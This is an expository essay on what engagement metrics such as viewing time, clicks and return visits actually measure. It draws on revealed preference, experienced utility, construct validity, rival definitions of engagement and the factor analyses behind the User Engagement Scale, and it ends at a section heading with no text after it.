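# User engagement: what clicks, viewing time and return visits measure

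## What could an engagement metric be measuring?

Software companies and researchers who study how people use computers usually call a person's involvement with a digital product, such as a video app, a news site or a chatbot, user engagement. Nobody can observe involvement directly. In *What is User Engagement?*, Jansen, Guan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 241 articles and found that researchers infer it from time spent, users' actions and what users report, and that their definitions disagree. Much of the evidence comes from logs. A logged action or its duration, such as a click, 40 seconds of viewing or a return visit the next day, is a behavioural signal. An engagement metric, such as average session length, is a number computed from many such signals. According to *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a business such as a music service with a flat monthly fee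 may treat engagement as a sign of whether subscribers will stay.

Suppose a person opens a video app to learn how to fix a dripping tap and watches for 90 minutes. A few of the videos are about taps, but most are not, and some of the others are fun. At the end the tap still drips, and the person wishes they had stopped an hour earlier. The app logs one 90-minute session. Whether that session was good depends on which of at least four things we take the 90 minutes to indicate.

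| Construct | Question it answers | When to judge it | Who judges | The tap evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Was the person's mind on the content? | At each moment of use | An observer, from signs such as reaction times, or the person if asked on the spot | Yes, for most of it |
| Hedonic satisfaction | Was it pleasant? | During use or shortly after | The person | In part |
| Task success | Did the use achieve what the person came to do? | When the person finishes or gives up | Anyone who has the stated criterion | No |
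| Considered approval | Does the person endorse having used the app this way? | Later, after reflection and with the relevant information | The person | No |

Attention is the closest to what the logs record, but even that match is loose, since a video can play with no one watching. People also pay attention to things that upset them, so attention doesn't necessarily mean they welcome what they see.

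Hedonic satisfaction is pleasure, whereas reported satisfaction is a person's answer to a question like "How satisfied were you with this session?" The tap owner might base that answer on the funny videos, the tap, or how little they had expected. Task success can only be judged against a criterion. The evening was a failure if the criterion is that the tap no longer drips, but it might be a success if the criterion is that the owner now knows which washer to buy. The owner's purpose sets the criterion, but a plumber can then check whether it was met as well as the owner can.

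Considered approval is harder to determine, because somebody has to decide how much reflection is enough and when to ask. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, illustrate this with a fictional meeting at a technology company. One executive wants to interrupt users now and then to ask whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. A colleague would rather show them a timeline of their past activities and have them rate how closely each one matches what their ideal self would do. The company's ethicist replies that regret is an imperfect guide, since a person who regrets one choice might have regretted the alternative even more. The tap owner could easily answer yes to the executive's question at minute 40 and still give the evening a low rating the next morning. Pleasure and approval can also conflict at a single moment.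 Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe a "guilty pleasure" in which someone enjoys a film while wishing that they didn't, so that their preference about their own preferences goes against the preference itself.

### Choice as evidence of what people want

The word "utility" is ambiguous here. Software designers use it for usefulness, which is the same as task success, and by that standard the tap evening had almost none. Economists often use it for welfare, meaning how well off the evening left the person overall, which is broader than any row of the table. The person may have been exhausted and benefited from an idle evening, or they may have lost sleep and had to pay for a plumber.

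One argument against needing the table is that the person could have closed the app at any minute and did not, so they must have preferred to watch, and the log already records that preference. This argument assumes revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how economics came to this idea. Economists had largely explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure until Vilfredo Pareto objected, around the start of the 20th century, that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure. Pareto held that economists should therefore work only with rankings of what people prefer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. Most economists did not follow Samuelson that far, and still tend to think of a preference as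 something in the mind, for which a choice is evidence.

The assumption is attractive to anyone who runs a website because choices are easy to record, whereas people's answers to questions depend on how and when they are asked. It also has a moral appeal. A libertarian character in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues argues that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm got it right, and that a designer who thinks otherwise is being patronising.

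But 90 minutes of viewing does not by itself show that the person wanted to spend the time that way. The tap owner chose repeatedly between watching the next video and closing the app, never between 90 minutes of videos and 20 minutes of videos with a working tap. Lyngs and colleagues also describe a smoker who is trying to quit and failing. Under a model that treats people's choices as optimal apart from random slips, the smoker may appear to truly prefer smoking. Even a genuine preference may not be good for the person who has it, which is why few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems (programs that select which items each user sees) has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and instead vaguely invokes economic theories that behavioural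 science has since contradicted.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) provides terms for one of these gaps. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is to live through, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. The paper gives the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock whenever the patient removes the toast. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utilities are equal even though their experienced utilities are very different.

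People with normal memory make a related mistake. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter, without telling them, warmed the water to 15°C. The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and more, yet when the experimenter asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one. The effect came mainly from people who had felt the pain ease at the end (17 of those 21 chose the long trial, against 5 of the other 11). In a repeat with 37 new participants, 65% chose the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues favour the explanation that people remember an episode roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its end, and give its length little or no weight.

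This matters for return visits because a return visit is a choice to repeat an experience. If such choices work as they did in the cold-water experiment, then a person's return to the app reflects their memory of the last session, and a strong last video might count for more than the dull hour before it. It is uncertain how widely the result applies. People also neglected duration when they judged pleasant film clips, but those clips lasted two minutes at most, and the participants in all these studies sat passively through short episodes. Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative.

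They also work out how to total up the pleasure of an episode without relying on memory. Write $u(t)$ for how pleasant the moment $t$ is, with zero for neutral and negative values for unpleasant moments. Then suppose three things: adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged, making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total, and replacing one stretch with a better one always raises it. Kahneman and colleagues prove that the total must then rank episodes by

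$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $v$ is some function that never decreases and equals zero at zero. For the tap evening, the log supplies $T$, which is 90 minutes. It does not supply $u$, which could have been below zero for half of that time, in which case a longer session might well mean a worse one.

Even a perfect record of $u$ would settle only the second row of the table. Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to situations where a separate value judgment has already made pleasure a relevant standard, which may not be the case for someone who mainly wanted a working tap.

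### How to check what a number measures

If people's choices alone don't show what viewing time is evidence of, someone has to find out. Psychologists have faced the same question about their tests since they began using them, and most of the useful ideas for answering it come from their work.

A construct is something that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from things they can observe, which they call indicators. Force in physics is one, as Jansen and colleagues point out; physicists infer it from mass and acceleration. Hunger is a messier one. A researcher could simply define hunger as the hours since an animal last ate, but Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, note that someone who means the body's need for food will not accept this, since the hours leave out how much energy the animal has spent. Minutes of viewing stand to enjoyment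 or approval much as hours since feeding stand to hunger. (Of the four constructs in the table, task success comes nearest to something that one can just go and look at.)

Reliability is the simpler of the two properties that a measure should have. A reliable measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, mention an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. It is hard to believe that the teaching changed that much. Viewing time is much more reliable, since two servers that time the same session will agree almost to the second. But even if both record 90 minutes, their agreement doesn't show whether that time indicates pleasure, approval or a phone left on the counter.

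Construct validity is how far a number reflects the construct that people take it to measure. It comes in degrees and has several parts, two of which matter most here. If viewing time measures pleasure, it should rise and fall with other measures of pleasure, such as ratings that users give in the middle of a session. This agreement is called convergent validity. Viewing time should also be distinguishable from measures of other things, such as attention, which is called discriminant validity. For example, sessions in which people were gripped and miserable should score lower than sessions in which they were gripped and happy. Viewing time can still correlate with attention, because pleasant things tend to hold attention, but it should not follow attention more closely than pleasure itself does.

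Measures can correlate because they share a method, even if they measure different things. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability, the agreement between very similar methods, on the same scale as validity, the agreement between very different ones. It reprints figures from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty, two different traits, correlated at .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with the association test's scores for courtesy. The results mostly reflected the method. Session length, number of videos watched and days active per month all come from the same log and may correlate simply because they all record that the user was present, so a strong correlation among them is weak evidence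 that any of them measures enjoyment.

Ruling out alternative interpretations takes more than one comparison. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In the example, further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with muddled thinking under electric shock, but are almost unrelated to social class or career aims. These results favor anxiety over ambition. Viewing time also has an alternative interpretation, because when an app starts the next video automatically, some of the minutes recorded come from people who merely didn't stop it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, suspect that something like this happened on Twitter, where watching a video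 presumably became a weaker signal once videos began to play automatically.

Deliberate actions need the same checks as viewing time, even though they look like safer measures. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter users sometimes marked a post as a favourite to find it again or to end a conversation. People also reply to posts that make them angry. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026) similarly warns that likes and comments on YouTube may express approval, criticism, curiosity or amusement. To find out which, researchers have to ask people why they clicked.

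Mistakes of this kind do more harm when someone acts on the number. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health systems that used the cost of patients' care to identify those who most needed extra care. Cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra care were Black.

A recommender logs what users do, learns to predict which items will draw a click, a reply or a long viewing from a given user, and ranks items by a score that combines these behaviours. In 2021 Milli and colleagues described the typical score as a weighted sum of behaviours such as favourites and clicks, with weights chosen by people at the company; they proposed estimating value as a hidden variable instead. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models the simplest case, a platform whose only goal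 is the total engagement of all its users. If designers take viewing time to stand for satisfaction and weight it heavily, the system will rank items to produce more evenings like the tap owner's, whereas scoring sessions by whether the repair worked would lead it to produce fewer. These choices also affect other users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that recommenders pool signals such as upvotes and watch time across many users to rank items for somebody else, so the tap owner's 90 minutes help determine what the next person with a dripping tap will see.

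## Do the definitions of engagement describe one thing?

We have to define engagement before we can check whether viewing time measures it. A common way to divide it into parts comes from research on schools, where the term is fairly new. Appleton and colleagues mention a 1985 review that found only two studies using it. The term caught on as educators looked for a remedy for boredom and high dropout rates, and researchers came to use it for anything from attending school to liking hard problems.

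Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris (2004), in *School Engagement*, sorted these uses into three dimensions. Behavioural engagement is taking part, which includes following the rules, doing the work and joining school activities. Emotional engagement covers pupils' reactions to teachers, classmates and lessons, such as interest, boredom or anxiety. Cognitive engagement is the effort pupils make to understand difficult ideas and their use of strategies such as checking their own understanding.

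The same three components also appear in research outside schools. Kelders, van Zyl and Ludden (2020), in *The Concept and Components of Engagement in Different Domains Applied to eHealth*, reviewed 69 articles on students, customers, patients, citizens, employees and users of digital products. They found little agreement on definitions, but behaviour, cognition and emotion kept recurring as components. Research on employees also uses another set of three, vigour, dedication and absorption, which correspond only roughly to the first set.

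| Dimension | An indicator | Nearest part of work engagement | A case where it is high and the other two are low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Lessons completed | Vigour: energy and persistence at work | An employee clicks through every page of a compulsory safety course, bored and thinking about lunch |
| Emotional | Answers to "Do you enjoy using this?" | Dedication: enthusiasm, pride and a sense that the work matters | Someone is very fond of a language app but has not opened it, or thought about the language, for a month |
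| Cognitive | Explaining how a new idea fits with an old one | Absorption: being so engrossed that time passes quickly | A pupil who dislikes maths stares out of the window, trying to see why a proof works |

Fredricks and colleagues describe a 1984 study that found real cases like the window-gazing pupil. Observers judged whether pupils were on task, and researchers then interviewed the pupils. Some who had looked busy said that they had not been thinking about the material, while many who had looked idle had been trying to connect it to things they already knew. A server log contains much less information than was available to these observers, who were in the room and could see the pupils' faces.

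Vigour, a part of work engagement, matches behavioural engagement only loosely because it is partly a feeling. An employee who works 60 hours a week out of fear of the boss scores high on behaviour but may have no vigour. "Cognitive" also changes its meaning between fields. In schools it mostly means effort to understand, whereas in research on software it often means attention, which is closer to absorption. Someone gripped by an hour of funny videos is cognitively engaged in the software sense but hardly at all in the school sense.

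Of the four constructs that a long session might indicate, only attention and pleasure therefore have rough counterparts among the three dimensions of behaviour, emotion and cognition. A questionnaire could cover all three dimensions perfectly and still not measure considered approval or task success, such as whether the user fixed the tap.

### Engagement as a process

The three dimensions describe what engagement consists of. In a paper also called *What is User Engagement?*, O'Brien and Toms (2008) wanted to know how it starts and stops as well. They drew up a list of attributes from earlier studies and from theories of play, aesthetics, information use and flow (complete absorption in an activity for its own sake). Some attributes belong mainly to the system, such as its looks, feedback, novelty and interactivity. Others belong mainly to the user: attention, pleasant feelings, and a sense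 of control and challenge. The list also includes endurability, which is a user's judgement that an experience was worthwhile and their willingness to repeat or recommend it.

They then interviewed 17 people in two Canadian cities who shopped online, searched the web, watched educational webcasts or played video games. Each person recalled an occasion when they had felt engaged. O'Brien and Toms found four stages in these accounts:

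1. At the point of engagement, something catches the person's interest. One interviewee had a recorded webcast playing while she tidied her office, until the speaker said something that drew her in.
2. During sustained engagement, the person's attention and interest hold, helped by new material, feedback, a suitable level of challenge and a feeling of control.
3. Disengagement follows when the person decides to stop or something stops them, such as tired eyes, a kitchen timer or a fault in the technology.
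4. Re-engagement may come minutes later, after a look at some email, or weeks later in a new session.

A server can record something like all four stages, as the start of a session, its length, its end and the next visit. But the interviews show that you can learn little from that record about why each stage happened. People stopped both because they had what they came for and because they were frustrated or bored. Some came back for fun, and one shopper described the store's emails offering $5 off as an incentive to return. Several interviewees also felt guilty about what they had put off while they were engaged, so they didn't wholly approve of even the experiences they picked out as engaging.

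The stages are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than their later influence might suggest. O'Brien and Toms based their interview questions on a framework in which every experience has a beginning, a middle and an end, which may explain why the answers had them too. They also asked about memorable occasions, and acknowledge that such accounts are part recall and part interpretation. Jansen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested the four stages empirically.

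O'Brien and Toms give two definitions. The first is the list of attributes they started with. The second, which they present as an expansion after the interviews, adds motivation, interest, awareness of one's surroundings and the perception of time. It also drops endurability and changes "positive affect" to "affect", which allows a person to be both engaged and miserable. The interviews contain plenty of frustration, anxiety and guilt, which may be why they removed "positive". But the paper's abstract gives the first definition, which is also the one that Jansen and colleagues call foundational.

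*Measuring user engagement*, by Lalmas, O'Brien and Yom-Tov, instead defines engagement as the quality of a user's experience that emphasises its positive aspects, particularly "the desire to use that application longer and repeatedly". Jansen and colleagues cite eleven works with nearly the same wording about positive aspects. Under this definition, 90 unpleasant minutes are not engagement, even if they look good in the log, so a company that wants to report engagement has to find out whether people enjoyed themselves.

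The definition has two problems. If engagement is positive by definition, researchers can't investigate whether engaged users enjoy themselves, and those who study compulsive use as a form of engagement need another word. The definition also ties a good experience to wanting more of it. Suppose the tap owner finds the right video at once, fixes the tap in ten minutes and has no wish to open the app again until something else leaks. The evening has gone about as well as it could, but the owner has very little desire to use the app longer.

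### How far apart are the definitions?

Doherty and Doherty (2019), in *Engagement in HCI*, reviewed 351 articles on engagement from across computer science and counted 102 definitions. (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.) Jansen and colleagues found a definition in 181 of their 241 articles. Of these definitions, 63.0% referred to what users do with the system, 56.9% to feelings and 27.6% to cognition. Many referred to more than one of these, but 38 referred only to what users do and 17 only to feelings.

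Jansen and colleagues also tried to measure how alike the definitions were. They used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, having learned from large amounts of writing to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two such lists, $a$ and $b$, is by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

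which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. With 181 definitions there are $181 \times 180 / 2 = 16{,}290$ pairs. Jansen and colleagues report that 95.8% of the pairs scored below 0.5, and about half scored below 0.2.

Jansen and colleagues take this as a sign of significant variation in how researchers define engagement. The wording certainly varies, but a low score need not mean that two definitions conflict. "A push or pull between objects" and "mass times acceleration" share no important words and would probably get a modest score, though a physicist would accept both as accounts of force. A short definition can also differ from a long one simply by leaving things out, and these definitions ran from 2 words ("salient intermediary") to 72, not counting common words like "the". Jansen and colleagues do not report how definitions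 of a settled construct would score, so it is hard to know whether 95.8% is a lot.

High scores can mislead too. The two definitions by O'Brien and Toms share most of their words and would presumably count as close, but they disagree about whether engagement must be pleasant. The same word can also have different meanings. When Jansen and colleagues sorted the definitions by content, they used "endurability" for repeated exchanges between user and system, which researchers can count in a log. For O'Brien and Toms, it involved remembering an experience as enjoyable and intending to repeat it.

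A second comparison covered only the 26 definitions from research on social media, where one would expect more agreement. There, 20.4% of pairs scored 0.5 or more, almost five times the 4.2% found across all the definitions. Researchers on the same topic therefore seem to agree somewhat more, though not by much. Jansen and colleagues conclude instead that the disagreement is just as bad within one community as across all of them.

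The content of the definitions is better evidence that researchers disagree about more than wording. About a fifth of the definitions (19.3%) include an outcome from the researchers' own field, such as better health. A researcher who defines engagement with a health app partly as getting healthier cannot test whether engagement makes people healthier, because part of the answer is already in the definition. A researcher who defines engagement as use of the app can test this.

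### One construct or a label?

Jansen and colleagues propose that researchers stop treating engagement as a construct for now, because the things people call engagement may have no common cause. If they don't, no amount of refinement will produce a single scale for them. The word would instead be a categorical label for whatever measures of system use a particular study defines. Researchers would say what they had measured, such as attention or time on a page, and would be wary of comparing their results with those of a study that had measured something else under the same name. Communities such as health or education could later agree on narrower definitions of their own.

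Fredricks and colleagues defend the opposite view for schools. They admit that work on engagement repeats older research on attitudes and motivation, often in vaguer terms, and that researchers count "effort" as behaviour in some studies and as cognition in others. Still, they think engagement has promise as a "meta" construct with three dimensions, because behaviour, emotion and cognition affect one another in the same child. A researcher who studies only one of them will miss, for example, a case where hard work helps only pupils who are also trying to understand.

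Evidence could support the claim that engagement is one construct with three dimensions. The dimensions would need to be more closely related to one another than to outside things like ability, or their combination would need to predict something that they do not predict separately. (The next section explains factor analysis, a statistical method for testing whether answers to a questionnaire group together in this way.) But the school research that Fredricks and colleagues reviewed often made this impossible to test, because it combined items on behaviour and emotion into a single score. A pupil who scores 5 for behaviour, 1 for emotion and 3 for cognition then gets the same average as a pupil who scores 3 on everything.

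Studies that measured the dimensions separately tended to find that they related to achievement in different ways. Behavioural engagement was associated with better grades and scores on tests of basic skills. Cognitive engagement was more likely to matter when a test required deep understanding. One study found that pupils feeling that they belonged at school and valuing it, which is part of emotional engagement, was associated with achievement among white pupils but not African American pupils. Most of this evidence is correlational, and teachers may give higher marks for visible effort, which would inflate the link between behaviour and grades. Engagement could still be a single construct, since parts of one thing can have different effects, but these findings are a good reason to examine the parts separately before combining them.

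Software tutors provide a more recent example. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied 10,235 pieces of code that students submitted in an introductory programming course at Berkeley, along with the feedback from two AI tutors. Both tutors ran on the same language model, but one of them first looked for likely misconceptions in a list written by instructors. For each message of $M$ sentences, a second language model judged whether sentence $j$ had influenced the student's next edit ($r_j = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and, if it had, whether the student had applied it correctly ($s_j$). This gives two scores:

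$$\text{relevance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j, \qquad \text{success} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

Students acted on more of the feedback from the misconception tutor than from the other tutor in all five assignments, by 9 to 21 percentage points. Their success in applying it was clearly higher in only the first two assignments, and slightly lower in the fourth. A single engagement score would have hidden this difference between how often students acted on feedback and how well they applied it. The two tutors ran in different years with different students, so the tutors may not fully explain these results.

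Both scores measure behaviour, which can be a poor guide to thought. Success rates were higher when a tutor gave away the answer than when it did not (67.8% against 50.9% for the first tutor, and 79.4% against 53.0% for the misconception tutor). Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying. They did not test what anyone learned, so this is an inference, though a plausible one. A student who pastes in the answer has acted on the feedback and applied it correctly, perhaps without thinking about the problem.

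The case for separate measures is strongest for health apps, whose purpose lies outside the app. Aktas, Cambon and Aromatario (2026), in *Engagement of Users in Digital Health Applications*, reviewed 52 articles and found four views of engagement: as use, as experience, as both, and as progress towards a health goal. Some of the studies suggest that infrequent use can work as well as frequent use, and that longer use may mean an app is hard to operate. An app can also entertain people without leading them to reflect on their habits. Kelders and colleagues note that people who use a health technology more often also benefit more, though not in every programme.

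Several of the articles therefore separate engagement with the app from engagement with the change in behaviour that the app is for. Some researchers speak of "effective engagement", meaning enough use to achieve the intended effect, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. Others prefer to replace definitions based on use with an account of how engagement develops over time, as *Towards an interdisciplinary theory of engagement* (2026) does for digital health. There is no sign that researchers are settling on a single definition. Cadoni, Gouveia and colleagues, who organised a 2026 conference meeting, still call the concept "contested and ambiguous" in *Knots & Flows* (2026) and prefer to make the variety visible.

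The label is the safer choice for anyone reading a log, but it has a drawback that Jansen and colleagues don't discuss. If engagement means whatever a study defines it to mean, no measure of it can be wrong, and a company can truthfully announce a 10% rise in engagement even if users were miserable for every extra minute. Most people will still take the announcement as good news. The label is safe only if it comes with the name of what was measured, such as a 10% rise in minutes viewed or in reported enjoyment. With a health app, it is uncertain even whether a rise or a fall is good news. Someone who stops smoking and deletes the app that helped them no longer uses it but is still fully engaged in staying off cigarettes, and a score that added app use to engagement in quitting would record a decline.

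## What does the User Engagement Scale measure?

The User Engagement Scale (UES) is a questionnaire for people who have used a website or a program. They read statements such as "I lost myself in this experience" and rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most questionnaires of its kind. Its parts are scored separately, so researchers can report which aspect of engagement went up.

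O'Brien and Toms (2010), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Survey to Measure User Engagement*, based the scale on the attributes from their earlier interviews. They collected 459 candidate statements, 350 from the interview transcripts and 109 from existing questionnaires, and cut them to 123 with help from an outside researcher and two small trials. In May 2007, 440 people recalled their last online shopping trip and rated all 123 statements. O'Brien and Toms then dropped most of the statements that nearly everyone agreed with, along with those that fitted poorly with the others in their group or belonged to several groups. This left 31 statements in six groups, or subscales. That summer, a large online bookseller emailed a second survey to 10,000 recent customers, and 802 completed it.

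| Original subscale | Statements | An example | Nearest construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | 7 | "The time I spent shopping just slipped away" | Attention |
| Perceived usability | 8 | "I found this shopping website confusing to use" | Displeasure, and partly task success |
| Aesthetic appeal | 5 | "This shopping website is attractive" | Pleasure, but only in how the site looks |
| Endurability | 5 | "Shopping on this website was worthwhile" | Considered approval and task success |
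| Novelty | 3 | "I continued to shop on this website out of curiosity" | None exactly; interest |
| Felt involvement | 3 | "This shopping experience was fun" | Attention and pleasure |

Endurability comes closest to an overall verdict, and O'Brien and Toms treat it as the summation of the experience. Its five statements are that the shopping was worthwhile, rewarding and a success, that it did not go as planned (agreement lowers the score), and that the person would recommend the site. None of them covers whether the person intends to return, although the definition of endurability includes that. Agreeing with the positive statements resembles considered approval, but nothing prompts people to reflect before they answer.

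The bookseller's customers gave endurability an average of 4.05, meaning they thought their shopping had been worth doing. They gave focused attention only 2.69, meaning that on the whole they had not been absorbed in it. All of them had bought something, so the survey missed people who gave up.

### How factor analysis groups answers

O'Brien and Toms identified the six subscales using factor analysis, which works from the correlations among people's answers. Suppose 400 people rate four statements: that they lost track of time, that they forgot their surroundings, that the site was confusing and that it was frustrating. People who agree with the first statement tend to agree with the second, and likewise for the third and fourth, but answers to the first pair are of little use for predicting answers to the other pair. Two hidden quantities, or factors, would be enough to explain this pattern.

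In its basic form, the method treats a person's answer to statement $i$ as

$$x_i = \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k + e_i,$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the person's levels on the $k$ factors and $e_i$ is everything peculiar to that statement, including carelessness. The number $\lambda$, known as a loading, says how strongly a statement depends on a factor. With a single factor and answers on a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between the two, and its square is the share of the variation in answers that the factor explains. A loading of 0.3 therefore means 9%, and a loading of 0.6 means 36%.

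Researchers still have to choose how many factors to use. Extra factors can only improve the fit, so a common rule (parallel analysis) keeps a factor only if it explains more of the variation in the answers than a factor calculated from random answers would. Researchers also have to name the factors, because the calculation shows which answers go together but not why.

### From six factors to four

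In the first survey, the six original factors explained about 63% of the variance, but attention, usability and aesthetics accounted for most of that. Endurability, novelty and felt involvement each added only 3 to 4%. Later studies of Facebook users, gamers, news readers and searchers tended to find four factors.

O'Brien, Cairns and Hall (2018), in *A practical approach to measuring user engagement*, went back to the original answers with a newer kind of factor analysis, which allows for the fact that people agree with some statements more readily than others. Parallel analysis pointed to four factors in both surveys. The variance explained by each model was as follows:

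| Survey | Usable respondents | One factor | Four factors | Six factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General shoppers | 427 | 37% | 49% | 34% |
| Bookseller's customers | 794 | 50% | 56% | 33% |

In the last column, six factors explain less variance than one, even though a six-factor model can reproduce anything a one-factor model can. This is probably because O'Brien and colleagues allowed the factors to correlate. Adding up squared loadings factor by factor then leaves out whatever the factors share, so the column probably understates how much the six factors explain.

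There is better evidence against six in where the statements ended up. Among the general shoppers, none of the three felt-involvement statements loaded above 0.3 on any of the six factors, and the usability statements split into two groups. Among the bookseller's customers, the sixth factor consisted of one usability statement that also belonged to another factor. Novelty had a further problem in that second survey, a reliability of only 0.59. (Reliability here means how well the statements in a subscale agree with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7.)

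But the two surveys did not produce the same four factors. Among general shoppers, attention and most of the novelty statements formed one factor, usability and felt involvement formed another, and aesthetics and endurability each formed their own. Among the bookseller's customers, attention, usability and aesthetics were clearly separate factors, and the fourth was a loose collection of the remaining statements. O'Brien and colleagues put all eleven remaining statements, from endurability, novelty and felt involvement, into a new subscale named reward, partly because they saw a valued outcome as the statements' common theme. Its reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.92 for both attention and usability and 0.90 for aesthetics.

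Wiebe and colleagues had found a similar fourth factor among gamers and named it satisfaction. O'Brien and Cairns (2015) objected to that name in *An empirical evaluation of the User Engagement Scale (UES)* and suggested "hedonic engagement". Satisfaction, pleasure and reward are different things, and the statistics cannot show which of them the factor measures.

The mixture can produce misleading scores. Suppose that the tap owner gives 5 to the six statements about curiosity, interest, involvement and fun, and the equivalent of 2 to the five about worth and success. The reward score is

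$$\frac{6 \times 5 + 5 \times 2}{11} \approx 3.6,$$

which is above the midpoint of 3, for an evening that the person does not think was worthwhile. Anyone who wants the person's verdict would do better to look at the five endurability statements by themselves.

### The short form

Few researchers have used all 31 statements, often because of the scale's length, so O'Brien and colleagues also made a 12-statement version with three statements for each subscale. For attention, people rate whether they lost themselves in the experience, time slipped away and they were absorbed. For usability, they rate whether the system was frustrating, confusing or taxing, and for aesthetics, whether it was attractive, aesthetically appealing and appealing to the senses. For reward, they rate whether using the system was worthwhile, the experience was rewarding and they felt interested.

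On these reward statements the tap owner would score (2 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 3, which is closer to the owner's opinion. O'Brien and colleagues left out the statement about fun, arguing that fun is not always a sign of engagement. They also left out the statements about success, plans and being unable to do what was needed. The short form therefore covers attention well and approval roughly. It covers pleasure only through statements about frustration and appearance, and has no direct question about task success.

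To validate the short form, O'Brien and colleagues used answers from 344 people who had searched a collection of about 1.5 million books in experiments over three years. Some tasks had a goal, such as choosing five books for a month on a desert island. In another, people explored until they were "completely and utterly bored". The table gives the reliability of each three-statement subscale and its correlation with the statements that the short form omits.

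| Short subscale | Reliability, bookseller | Reliability, book search | Correlation with omitted statements, bookseller | Correlation with omitted statements, book search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Perceived usability | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Aesthetic appeal | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Reward | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

These are good figures for so few statements, and the short form looks like a fair substitute for the long one. However, everyone in the book-search experiments rated the full set, and O'Brien and colleagues chose the 12 statements afterwards, so the figures do not show how people answer the short form on its own. Correlations between two parts of one questionnaire are also weak evidence of what either part measures, because both use the same method.

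### Does attention belong with the rest?

If engagement is one thing with several aspects, a single general factor should influence answers to all the statements. O'Brien and colleagues looked for such a factor in each dataset, and the first two datasets gave conflicting results. Among the general shoppers, only one of the seven attention statements, "I was absorbed in my shopping task", loaded above 0.3 on the general factor, at 0.41. Among the bookseller's customers, all seven loaded between 0.57 and 0.66.

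Taken alone, the first result implies that you could know a shopper had lost track of time and still have little idea whether they thought well of the experience. A total score that included attention would then add unlike things. The second result implies that absorbed customers also tended to give good ratings, so a total has some meaning. But even with a loading of 0.66, more than half of the variation in answers to a statement comes from other causes. The correlations that O'Brien and Toms had reported in 2010 show the same shift, with attention and endurability correlating at 0.14 in the first survey and 0.42 in the second.

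It is unclear why the surveys differ. The general shoppers recalled visits to many kinds of shops, while the other group all recalled the same bookseller, where becoming absorbed in browsing may be part of the appeal. The two surveys alone are not enough to test this guess.

The book-search data help somewhat. All seven attention statements loaded on a single factor there too, at 0.44 to 0.67. O'Brien and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model, in which each statement depends on a general factor and a factor for its own subscale. Six of the seven attention statements depended more on the attention factor than on the general one. For example, "The time I spent using Application X just slipped away" loaded at 0.67 on attention and 0.21 on the general factor. The exception was again the statement about being absorbed, perhaps because people say they were absorbed only when something interested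 them, but can lose track of time doing anything.

The statement that the system was worthwhile had the highest loading on the general factor (0.71), followed by willingness to recommend it (0.64) and fun (0.62). So what all the items share looks more like a good opinion of the experience than like attention. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that engagement is a single concept with four distinct parts. They estimate that the whole model captures about 88% of the variance and the general factor alone about 45%. Some of that 45% could be good mood or goodwill towards the system, which would raise all of a person's ratings in one sitting.

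### Scoring two opposite experiences

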